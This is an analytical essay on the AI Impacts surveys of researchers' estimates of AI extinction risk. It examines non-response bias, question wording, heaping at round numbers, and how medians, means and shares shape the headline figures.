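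Sundin also complained that people with a paper at one of two conferences are not a representative sample of AI researchers. This objection concerns who was invited to take the survey, so even a 100% response rate would not resolve it. He concluded that the survey is one data point among many, and that people should neither ignore it nor make it central to their case.

### How large the bias could be

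Correcting 4% to 17% still leaves 83% of the invited people silent. How much their silence matters depends on two quantities. If *r* is the response rate, the average answer among everyone invited is *r* times the responders' average plus (1 − *r*) times the non-responders' average. Subtracting this from the responders' average gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (responders' average − non-responders' average)

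The mean on the general variant in 2023 was 16.2%, with a response rate of 15%. If the people who didn't respond would have averaged 6%, the true mean is about 7.5%, and the survey's figure is too high by about 8.7 percentage points (0.85 × the 10.2-point gap between the two groups). If they would also have averaged 16.2%, there is no bias. So a low response rate doesn't create bias by itself, but it means that almost all of any difference between respondents and nonrespondents becomes bias in the result.

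The same reasoning works for shares. Suppose that worried researchers are *k* times as likely to answer as the rest, and that they make up a share *s* of those who answer. Each worried respondent then stands for fewer people than each unworried one does. Counting the unworried *k* times over restores the balance, and the true share of worried researchers is:

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

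Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used an example of this kind in his reply to the critic on the forum. He took 40% as the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad, and supposed that worried people were three times as likely to respond as others. He wrote that the true share would then be about 20% (the formula gives 18%). The table applies the formula to his example and to two results from 2023.

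| How likely the worried are to answer, compared with the rest | Christiano's example: 40% of responders | At least 10% on the control variant: 51.4% of responders | At least 5% on the extremely-bad-outcome question: 57.8% of responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| two thirds as likely | 50% | 61% | 67% |
| equally likely | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 41% | 48% |
| 2 times | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 3 times | 18% | 26% | 31% |

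By this calculation, the claim that "half of AI researchers" put the danger at 10% or more fails if people who would give such an estimate are just 6% more likely to answer than everyone else. The claim that a majority give at least 5% fails if people who would do so are more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer. On the control variant, the weaker claim that at least a quarter of researchers put the danger at 10% or more holds even if those researchers are three times as likely to answer.

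Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large and said a twofold one would surprise him. The biggest differences AI Impacts had measured, such as the one between academics and industry staff, were a factor of about 1.5, and he expected any effect of opinion to be no larger. That would put the 40% between 30% and 50%. He had seen no literature that would help estimate the effect, so the 1.5 limit is an informed guess. It could be too low, because people's interest in a subject may influence whether they respond more than their employer does.

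Without a guess about how nonrespondents would have answered, a low response rate leaves a wide range of possible results. Suppose 15% of those invited answer, and half of them give estimates above some threshold. Then 7.5% of everyone invited are known to be above the threshold, and 7.5% are known not to be. The remaining 85% could all be on either side, so the true share above it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. If 60% answered and split evenly, the range would still be 30% to 70%. Narrowing it further requires evidence about who answered and why, so the case for the survey depends on that evidence.

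### What the invitation revealed

AI Impacts' 2023 invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace reports that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. With 2,778 respondents, that is roughly 490 people, and they could see only the first three pages, with extinction appearing on the third. More than 15,000 others never reached the first page. Almost all the non-respondents had therefore seen an email but no questions, so it is unlikely that many researchers stayed away because they disliked being asked about extinction.

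Recipients could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction, because the emails gave some team members' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues concede that recipients were becoming more likely to recognize the surveys as they attracted attention, and the 2023 invitations went out only months after Tegmark's essay. Grace replies that the linked pages hardly emphasize extinction. The abstract of the 2016 paper doesn't mention it, and the 2022 summary doesn't mention it until later on.

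Grace also tried different affiliations and logos in 2022, including those of Oxford University and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no pattern she could distinguish from chance. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the email at the same time. Even a careful experiment on response rates would not have ruled out bias, because a logo could attract some worried people and repel as many sceptics, which would change the answers without changing the response rate.

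The comparison with 2016 is more persuasive. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, and more than a fifth of those invited responded, yet the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023. If recognition of AI Impacts were producing the result, the 2016 median should have been lower. Opinion in the field and the selection of respondents could have shifted in opposite directions between the rounds, but the two changes would have had to cancel out.

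Grace accepts that specialists in AI safety probably answer more often than others. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. To put an upper bound on the number of specialists, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer a specialist would be expected to give. If all of them were above the threshold in question, removing them would lower a result of 50% to 44%, and the share who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 57.8% to 53%. Safety specialists therefore can't account for most of the concern in the survey, though they could account for the difference between "half" and "nearly half".

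### Dropping out and skipping questions

The 2023 figures rule out some critics' suspicion that respondents gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, leaving only those who believed in the risk to answer. About 5% of those who started the survey did not reach the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, got answers from 90%. Respondents had to answer the question about five outcomes before they could continue.

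Grace considers the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% of respondents all left before the final extinction question and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped it. The true medians would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. She adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

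She also takes the low drop-out rate as a sign that few people avoided the survey, because those who object to the subject should also leave when they reach it. This inference is weaker. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a questionnaire and expects $50 at the end has a good reason to finish even if they object to the subject, while someone who deletes the invitation has no such reason to continue.

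### Sector, seniority, gender and region

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and sector.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the overall rate | What the survey found about the group's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | same extinction median as academics, 5% |
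| Women | 66% | less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | citations made no significant difference to HLMI dates |
| People in Asia | 84% | higher extinction median, 10%, among those who took their first degree there |

Differences in response rates bias a survey's results only if the groups that answered less often also hold different opinions. Some of these gaps in participation are large, but the corresponding differences in opinion are mostly small. Women made up about a tenth of each sample. If a tenth of the people invited were women, their lower response rate would have reduced their share of the answers by about 3 percentage points, so even a 20-point difference between women and men would shift the overall result by less than one point. The regional gap weakens the critics' case, because more answers from Asia would have raised the extinction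 figures.

Highly cited researchers were among the less likely to answer. This deserves more attention than it usually gets, because public claims often describe the respondents as leading figures. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic factors had little connection with opinions about HLMI, which suggests that more answers from senior researchers would not have changed the results much. However, that finding reflects only the senior researchers who responded.

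The whole comparison has the same weakness, because it can detect only biases that follow from traits anyone can look up. If worried academics answer more often than unworried academics of the same age, sex and country, the two samples can match on every public trait and still differ in opinion.

### People who had thought little about the subject

Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern, those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For them, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it.

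This is good evidence against the suspicion that committed worriers produced the 5% median, because the median stays where it is without them. It also makes recognition of AI Impacts less important, since people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to know who works on it. (Their inexperience raises a separate doubt, about how much their estimates are worth.)

The check is less reassuring about the share who gave 10% or more, and here the preprint's figures are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues report that 34% of the 621 people who had thought little gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot. But another table in the same appendix gives the second group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of the group answered above 10%. The percentages also fit poorly with the results for the whole sample. They imply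 that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,020 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. That leaves about 20 among the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

The preprint's 41% and 71% figures are probably swapped. It gives 41% as the share of the same 1,113 people who gave more than 10% to an extremely *good* outcome. If 41% belongs to the bad outcome and 71% to the good one, about 37% of the middle group gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, and the two tables agree. This assumes that "greater than 10%" is a slip for "at least 10%", which also occurs elsewhere in the preprint. In either case, 34% of respondents who had thought little about the subject gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, slightly below the 38% for the whole sample.

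Committed sceptics could still be missing. People who have thought hard about extinction from AI, concluded that it is nonsense and refused to take part are absent from every group of respondents, including this one. Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, is one example. If such people made up more than about 14% of everyone invited, and the other non-responders resembled the respondents, the true share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would be below half.

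### How other surveys compare

Defenders of the survey often reply that a 15% response rate is normal. Grace and colleagues cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A US National Research Council survey of life scientists got 15.7%. A more recent poll of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

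The critic on the forum was unimpressed, noting that 26% is much higher than 15% and that few surveys pay so well. Hamilton's analysis is also more than twenty years old. Even a response rate identical to other surveys' would show only that AI Impacts recruited competently. If large email surveys usually get no answer from most of the people they contact, the respondents to any of them may be unrepresentative, and a typical response rate is no evidence that the people who answered this one were typical researchers.

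### The 2024 round

The problem grew in 2024, when the response rate fell to 10%. The multiplier in the bias formula rose from 0.85 to 0.90, and if half of the respondents are above a threshold, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. In the same round, the median on the general variant doubled. Part of that rise could have come from a change in who answered rather than a change in researchers' views, and the published response rate isn't enough to tell the two apart.

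Removing people who were invited by mistake should do little harm if AI Impacts identified them from publication records, without regard to their answers. The remaining sample is large enough to keep random error small, so the doubts about this round concern who was in the sample.

Portfolio warns that the sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole. It is likely to include too few staff from the leading AI companies, both because those companies are publishing less at the six venues and because industry researchers invited in 2023 were much less likely to respond. Reminders and payments can raise the response rate, but they can't reach people who aren't invited.

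It is hard to say whether this error makes the estimates too high or too low. Academics and industry staff gave the same median estimate in 2023, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies building the most advanced systems. Researchers at those companies may know more about the danger, or may have joined because they were less worried by it. The public warnings from company researchers in autumn 2026 came from individuals who chose to speak, so they are also subject to selection bias.

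For the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, out of almost 20,000 invited. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says this might suggest that opinion explains about 10% of refusals, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

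Twelve people who explained why they declined are too few to support an estimate in either direction. Even if they were a random sample of everyone who declined, two out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal are not a random sample. The other reasons are also hard to interpret. Grace points out that a researcher who cites lack of time might have found the time if the subject had worried them more.

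### A test that could settle the dispute

The critic on the forum proposed inviting fewer people and paying them more, for example 4,000 people at $100 each. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate, which the critic found hard to believe. But in her later post, she lists paying some respondents much more as one of the ways AI Impacts could still measure the bias.

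A small survey could be useful if its response rate were high. AI Impacts might draw 300 names at random from its list, ask only the extinction question and a few others, offer $500 for a response, and follow up with each person by telephone or through colleagues. If 70% answered, the payments would total $105,000, compared with about $139,000 for paying every respondent $50 in 2023. The margin of random error would be about 7 percentage points, wider than in the main survey. But if half of the 210 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all 300 who held that view would be between 35% and 65%, whatever the other 90 thought. With a 15% response rate and the same split, the range would be 7.5% to 92.5%.

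The team would then compare the answers with those from an ordinary round run at the same time. If the two agreed, critics would have little basis for the non-response argument. If the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more was a half in the ordinary round but only a quarter in the other, the "half of AI researchers" claim would be wrong, and the formula would give the threefold selection effect that Christiano thought implausible.

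Existing survey data may offer an easier way to test whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. In 2022, reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8% or 9% to 17%, so about half of the respondents needed prompting. If worried researchers were keener to take part, those who replied to the first email should have given higher probabilities of extinction than those who replied only after the last reminder. The paid and unpaid groups in the 2023 pilot allow a similar comparison.

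## What the questions asked

The figures would depend on how each person understood the question even if everyone AI Impacts invited had replied. The general variant of the extinction-or-disempowerment question is a single sentence, so respondents had to decide what counts as disempowerment, how far ahead to look, and what to assume people would do about the danger in the meantime.

### Two outcomes in one number

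A respondent who typed 10% gave one probability for two different outcomes. Humanity cannot be both extinct and alive but powerless, so the answer is a sum:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

AI Impacts recorded only each respondent's total for extinction and disempowerment combined. A researcher who gave 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment would enter the same 10% as one who gave 0.1% to extinction and 9.9% to disempowerment. A respondent's probability for extinction alone could therefore be anything from zero to the figure they entered. The median for extinction alone was somewhere between 0% and 5% on the general variant in 2023, and between 0% and 10% in 2024.

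Grace says AI Impacts chose the wider wording because it is interested in any scenario that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She also cites some evidence that the share meaning literal extinction, though unknown, is low. This evidence is thin, consisting of the written comments about other disasters and her impression that AI researchers often worry more about other issues.

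She adds that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. That is reasonable when deciding whether the danger deserves attention, since permanent subjugation would be a catastrophe too. But the distinction matters to someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing them. Grace also points out that the two outcomes may have different causes. A researcher who pictures an engineered virus and one who pictures governments slowly handing their decisions to machines could give the same answer but want quite different laws.

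"Disempowerment" is also vague. The word "similarly" means the loss has to be about as permanent and severe as extinction, so a strict reader might exclude a future in which machines rule but people live comfortably, though others would include it. It is also unclear whether the term covers a small group using AI to rule everyone else forever, since part of the species would keep its power.

Grace and colleagues observe that answers to the older question about five outcomes are close to those on the direct questions, which might suggest that most of what respondents meant by "extremely bad" was extinction or disempowerment. The 2023 medians fit this interpretation, at 5% for both the older question and the general variant, but the means don't, since they were 9% for the older question and 16.2% for the general variant.

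This difference is harder to explain than a difference between two groups, because nearly everyone who answered a direct question had answered the older one earlier in the same survey. The older question covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that HLMI will exist, so its figures should be higher, if anything. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a forum discussion of the results, suggested that some people may believe severe disempowerment is good. The commenter then realised that the discussion was about a different pair of questions, but the suggestion fits this pair well. Someone who thinks humanity should eventually hand over to machines, or who considers disempowerment only "on balance bad", could give disempowerment a high probability and "extremely bad" a low one.

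The answer format may also matter. On the older question, respondents have to take each percentage point they give the worst outcome from one of the other four, while on the direct question they fill in a single number. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome on the older question fell by about a third, while the mean on the general variant of the direct question rose slightly. A journalist who looked only at the older question could have reported that researchers had become much less worried.

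### Deadlines and safeguards

The general variant has no time limit, so researchers who agree about the yearly risk can give different answers. If two researchers both think that AI carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, one who is thinking about the next 50 years should answer 4.9%, and one who is thinking about the next 500 should answer 39%.

The missing deadline seems to have made little difference. In 2023 the 100-year variant and the general variant had the same median, and their means were 14.4% and 16.2%. Answers varied so widely that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents placed almost nine tenths of the risk within a century. The forum commenter found it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lies beyond that. Both groups may instead have had the same few decades in mind and paid little attention to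 the time limit.

AI Impacts also didn't tell respondents whether to assume that governments and companies will take precautions. Imagine a researcher who puts the danger at 30% if nobody acts and 3% under strict regulation, and who thinks there is a two-thirds chance of strict regulation. Her overall forecast is 12%:

(1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 3%) = 12%

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 12% overall, but at 30% if nobody intervenes. She should answer 12% if she reads the question as asking for a forecast, and 30% if she reads it as asking where the technology is heading without intervention.

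Whether respondents allowed for future regulation in their estimates matters to both sides of the policy debate. An opponent of regulation may cite a low figure from people who gave it because they expect regulation. A supporter may cite a high figure as the danger that new laws would remove, even though the respondents had already allowed for those laws.

The audience survey at Harvard hints that an explicit assumption might change the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes adding a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the general variant, and lists this among the likely reasons why the audience gave far higher figures than the researchers. But the audience was also self-selected, so it is unclear how much the extra word contributed. AI Impacts could test the effect of an explicit assumption by giving half of its respondents a version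 that rules out new safeguards. It already states an assumption of this kind in its question about the timing of HLMI, which asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

### Loss of control

The general variant covers any way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, including terrorists using AI to design a virus and governments fighting a war with AI weapons. The control variant covers only cases where humans lose control of AI. Estimates for the general variant should therefore be at least as high, but in both 2022 and 2023 the median was 5% for the general variant and 10% for the control variant.

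Each respondent saw only one variant, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the answers of the group as a whole are incoherent. Because the variants were assigned at random, consistent answers would have put the medians in the opposite order, apart from sampling error.

Other results make the order look even stranger. In 2024, fewer than half of respondents saw serious cause for concern in a powerful AI with wrongly set goals, while around 70%, according to Portfolio, saw it in dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits some leading AI systems would have by 2043, and respondents rated taking actions to attain power the least likely. Neither result is about extinction, and a person can be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Still, the results don't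 suggest that the profession sees loss of control as the main danger.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test, because Grace and colleagues published the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. The typical random error in the difference between two means is:

standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of people in each group. For 2023 this gives √(23²/1321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 percentage points. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap of 3.2 points. That is 2.7 times the standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The gap in 2022 was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. For the two rounds combined, the odds against chance are roughly 600 to 1.

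Heaping, or answering in round numbers, explains why the difference looks so large. Many people choose 5% or 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. In 2023, about 340 of the 661 people who saw the control variant gave 10% or more. If ten of them had typed 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. Comparing the means is a better guide to the size of the effect than the doubled median, and the control mean was only about a fifth higher than the general mean. But heaping can't explain why the control variant drew higher answers, since both groups were free to round.

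Vividness is a more promising explanation. The control variant gives respondents a story, in which people build machines and then cannot control them, while the general variant leaves them to think of one. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely a deadly flood in North America was, and another how likely a California earthquake was to cause one. The second group gave higher figures, even though their question covered only some of the floods the first group was asked about. AI researchers may have made the same mistake.

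They may also have made no mistake, if they understood the control variant differently. It asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome, and a hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only what would follow from it. The chance of catastrophe *if* people lose control can, without contradiction, be far higher than the chance of catastrophe from AI overall. The wording also makes the cause resemble the outcome, because people who can't control advanced AI systems have already lost some of their power.

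The published results can't show whether vividness or misreading led people to give higher figures for the control variant. AI Impacts could test this by asking a small group both questions side by side. People misled by a vivid story would probably notice the problem and correct one of their answers, while people who had misread the control variant would give a higher figure for it and see no conflict.

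For 2024, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% for the general variant and 18.2% for all three variants together. If AI Impacts again gave the general variant to about half of the respondents, the other two averaged about 18.1%. The control variant could then have had a lower mean than the general variant only if the gap between the 100-year and general variants had nearly closed. The puzzle therefore probably remains, at least in the means.

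Grace defends the survey's best-known result by arguing that the narrower events it asked about are all part of a broader one. If some people put at least 5% on catastrophe at any time, others at least 5% on catastrophe within a century, and others at least 5% on catastrophe through loss of control, then the whole group can be said to put at least 5% on catastrophe from AI. This works for 5% because the median answer to each version of the question was at least 5%.

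The same argument doesn't extend to 10%. An advocate could argue that if half of researchers put at least 10% on loss of control, half must put at least 10% on AI catastrophe of any kind. But fewer than half of the people who answered the general variant in 2023 gave 10% or more. A sceptic could argue from those answers that the median for loss of control should have been 5% or less. The two results conflict, and we can't tell by logic alone which one to correct.

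### Tasks and occupations

The clearest sign that wording matters comes from the questions about timing. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI will be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" will be. Full automation means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI means that they could build such machines for every task. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI.

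Respondents put it decades later. In the table, each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between answers to the two questions was also more than sixty years in 2016. It has shrunk in each of the last two rounds, but in December 2024 researchers still answered either 18 years or 74, depending on which question they got.

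Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest several causes. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption, so the people asked about jobs may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. For that to be the main cause, respondents would have to expect disruption to delay the technology by decades, and the HLMI dates would be earlier than the dates they actually expect. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

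The order of the questions could matter too. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Many named jobs in computing and mathematics, science or healthcare. Someone who has just thought of such a job has a specific obstacle in mind, so a later date is a natural answer. Vivid examples may therefore have pushed the two results in different directions, raising the risk estimates when the example was a danger and delaying the automation dates when it was an obstacle.

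*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 2023 gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts as evidence of framing effects. But it defines HLMI as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much easier standard than AI Impacts' definition, which includes every task. Under the review's definition, a long wait between HLMI and full automation would make sense, because the last few professions might be very hard to automate. The gap is puzzling only under AI Impacts' definition.

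Answer format has a large effect on forecasts even when the event is the same. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports a combined forecast of 29 years until an even chance of HLMI from people asked for years, and 46 years from people asked for probabilities by fixed dates. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

The analysts' choices add to the uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a published date depends on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

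The extinction figures involve no curve-fitting, but wording can still affect them. Grace and colleagues write that if seemingly unimportant changes in framing produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answers are "not an accurate guide". This warning is about the forecasts in general, so it applies to extinction as much as to dates. Grace also argues that the 5% median is robust, because three of the four questions gave 5% in 2023 and the other gave 10%. But three of the questions are almost identical, and all four ask for percentages. None asks how likely humanity is to survive and stay in charge, or how likely extinction is on its own. The agreement therefore shows that small changes in wording have small effects on the extinction figures, which was not true of the dates, but it doesn't show what larger changes would do.

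Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than any single figure. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier both among people asked for years and among people asked for probabilities, although the two groups gave different dates. Likewise, if the extinction figures rise when similar people answer the same question, the rise is better evidence that opinion has changed than the figures are of how large the risk is.

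### Percentages and odds

The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of close to a million.

The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

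Each of the two changes could have affected the answers. People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. People asked to fill in "1 in X" can write a million as easily as a hundred. The lightning example also gives them a point of comparison, and anyone who thinks AI is less likely to end humanity than lightning is to kill a particular person has to choose a number above 300,000.

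If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% median would reflect the answer box more than their beliefs. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, although they think expertise and training in mathematics might reduce it. Grace gives several reasons for doubting that the effect is a big problem.

One is that the effect is extreme and that, as far as she knew in October 2025, only one study had observed it. Having only one result justifies caution about the size of the effect but doesn't justify ignoring it, particularly when AI Impacts' own timing questions show that researchers are sensitive to answer format. The group could resolve much of the uncertainty by giving a few hundred respondents the "1 in X" version.

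She also says that even if other studies confirmed the effect, someone would still have to show that the low answers are more reliable. She is right, because the lightning example could pull answers down just as a percentage box could push them up. But that doesn't make the percentages more reliable. If nobody knows which format reflects what people believe, a defender of the survey can't assume that AI Impacts used the right one.

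Grace next argues that if comparisons with other improbable events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who have thought hard about the subject should give lower figures, because they have had time to come across such events. Their figures are similar or somewhat higher. This is her weakest point, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so their high estimates may have come first. Many of them may also never have compared the risk with lightning.

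Her best argument is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and if 5% means almost nothing, it is unclear what those answers mean. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant one in a million.

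This is a better defense of the high answers than of the median. Some people may use 5% as a loose way of saying "unlikely", without having a particular number in mind, though rounding alone wouldn't turn one in a million into 5%. On the general variant in 2023, more than half of respondents answered below 10%. If they all meant something close to zero, the median would be close to zero too. The mean would still be almost 13%, because those answers together contribute at most about 3.4 points of the original 16.2%.

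## How the choice of median, mean or share changes the headline

Kauk notes that answers to the general variant in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. A headline has room for one number, and the choice of number can affect readers' impressions more than a real change in researchers' opinions would.

A single figure hides how widely the 2022 answers about an extremely bad outcome varied. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it 0%. The other 27% answered in between, where the median of 5% falls. Of the 559 respondents, 50 gave it a chance of 50% or more.

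The 25% who gave the worst outcome 0% probably include people who thought extinction very unlikely as well as people who thought it impossible. Respondents were dividing 100% among five outcomes, and someone who thought the worst had a 0.3% chance might well have entered 0.

The 2024 answers to the three direct variants were just as scattered. Based on Portfolio's figures, 49% of respondents put the probability below 10%, 25% put it between 10% and just under 25%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The upper quartile, which separates the highest quarter of answers from the rest, was therefore 25% or slightly higher.

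### Nine answers

A small invented example makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 90%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The nine answers add up to 138, so the mean is 15.3%. Four of the nine researchers gave 10% or more, but two gave more than 10%. Suppose the researcher who said 5% says 10% instead, and nobody else changes their answer.

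| Summary | Original answers | After one answer changes from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Share giving 10% or more | 44% | 56% |
| Share giving more than 10% | 22% | 22% |

Because one person raised their estimate by five percentage points, a journalist could now accurately write that the estimated risk has doubled, that it has barely moved, or that respondents who believe in a 10% risk have gone from a minority to a majority.

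The median best shows what a researcher in the middle of the field thinks. It depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it, so if the median is 10%, an answer of 90% affects it no more than an answer of 11% would. This protects the result from jokes, typing errors and misread questions.

The same property makes the median a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention. That calculation multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, and someone with no reason to trust any of the nine researchers more than the others should use the mean as the chance. The pessimist then has a one-in-nine chance of being right, which alone contributes 10 points to the 15.3% mean, so a planner who used the median would ignore most of the danger the group described.

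But the mean is only as reliable as the extreme answers. Without the pessimist, it drops from 15.3% to 6%. In the 2023 data, the top 5% of answers to the general variant were about 70% or higher, so they contributed at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean, more than a fifth of it. Anyone who uses the mean should be willing to say that those respondents deserve as much trust as everyone else.

Some forecasters try to limit the influence of extreme answers by averaging odds instead of percentages. For nine people, they multiply the nine odds together and take the ninth root. This method handles high answers well, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%, so an analyst has to replace each zero with a small positive number. In the example, treating each 0% as 0.1% gives a combined estimate of 3.9%, while treating it as one in a million gives 0.9%. A quarter of respondents answered 0%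 in 2022, so the analyst's guess about what they meant could largely determine the result.

Writers don't always say why they chose one summary over another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives researchers' "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The review presents such estimates as inputs to policy decisions, for which the mean is a defensible choice. But it lists the figure alongside the personal estimates of well-known people, so a reader could easily mistake 14.4% for a typical researcher's view.

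### Round numbers

Heaping, the habit of answering in round numbers, can make a median jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Grace suggested this as one reason the control variant had twice the median of the general one in 2022, noting that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

In the control variant, exactly 81 of the 162 respondents gave 10% or more, by Sundin's count. With an even number of answers, the median is usually the point halfway between the two middle ones. Here, one was below 10% and the other was 10% or more. If they were 5% and 10%, the median would be 7.5%. AI Impacts reported 10%, so either its count differed slightly from Sundin's or the highest answer below 10% was very close to it. With one fewer answer of 10% or more, the median would have been below 10% on any rule, and campaigners would have had to write that "nearly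 half" of respondents gave at least 10%.

Heaping at 10% also makes the share of respondents who answered at least 10% very different from the share who answered more than 10%. The January 2024 preprint confused the two, and so does the results section of the peer-reviewed journal version, where Grace and colleagues describe the shares for the three direct variants as those who estimated "a greater than 10% chance". AI Impacts used the correct wording, "10% or more", on its blog.

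The published figures show only roughly how much the slip matters. On the general variant, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, and no answer could be below zero, so the upper quartile was at least 19%. That means between 25% and 47% of respondents gave more than 10%. Anyone can count the exact share from the public data.

Turning a median into a share can also understate a result. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more. Many people answer exactly 5%, so the share who answer 5% or more can be well above half. On the question about an extremely bad outcome, it was 58%.

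### How much opinion moved between rounds

The median on the general variant doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, much as it did in the nine-person example. In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would have doubled if about 40 others had answered 10% instead of 5%. That change would have raised the mean by only 0.15 percentage points.

The mean rose by 2.1 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so more must have changed than a few answers near the middle. Everyone adding two points would produce that rise, but so would one person in twenty adding about forty. The upper quartile on the general variant in 2023 must have been between 19% and 24%, because the lower quartile can't be higher than the median. In 2024 the upper quartile across all three variants was at least 25%. So some of the increase probably came from people with high estimates, although the comparison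 is inexact because the 2024 figure includes the control variant, which has drawn higher answers in the past.

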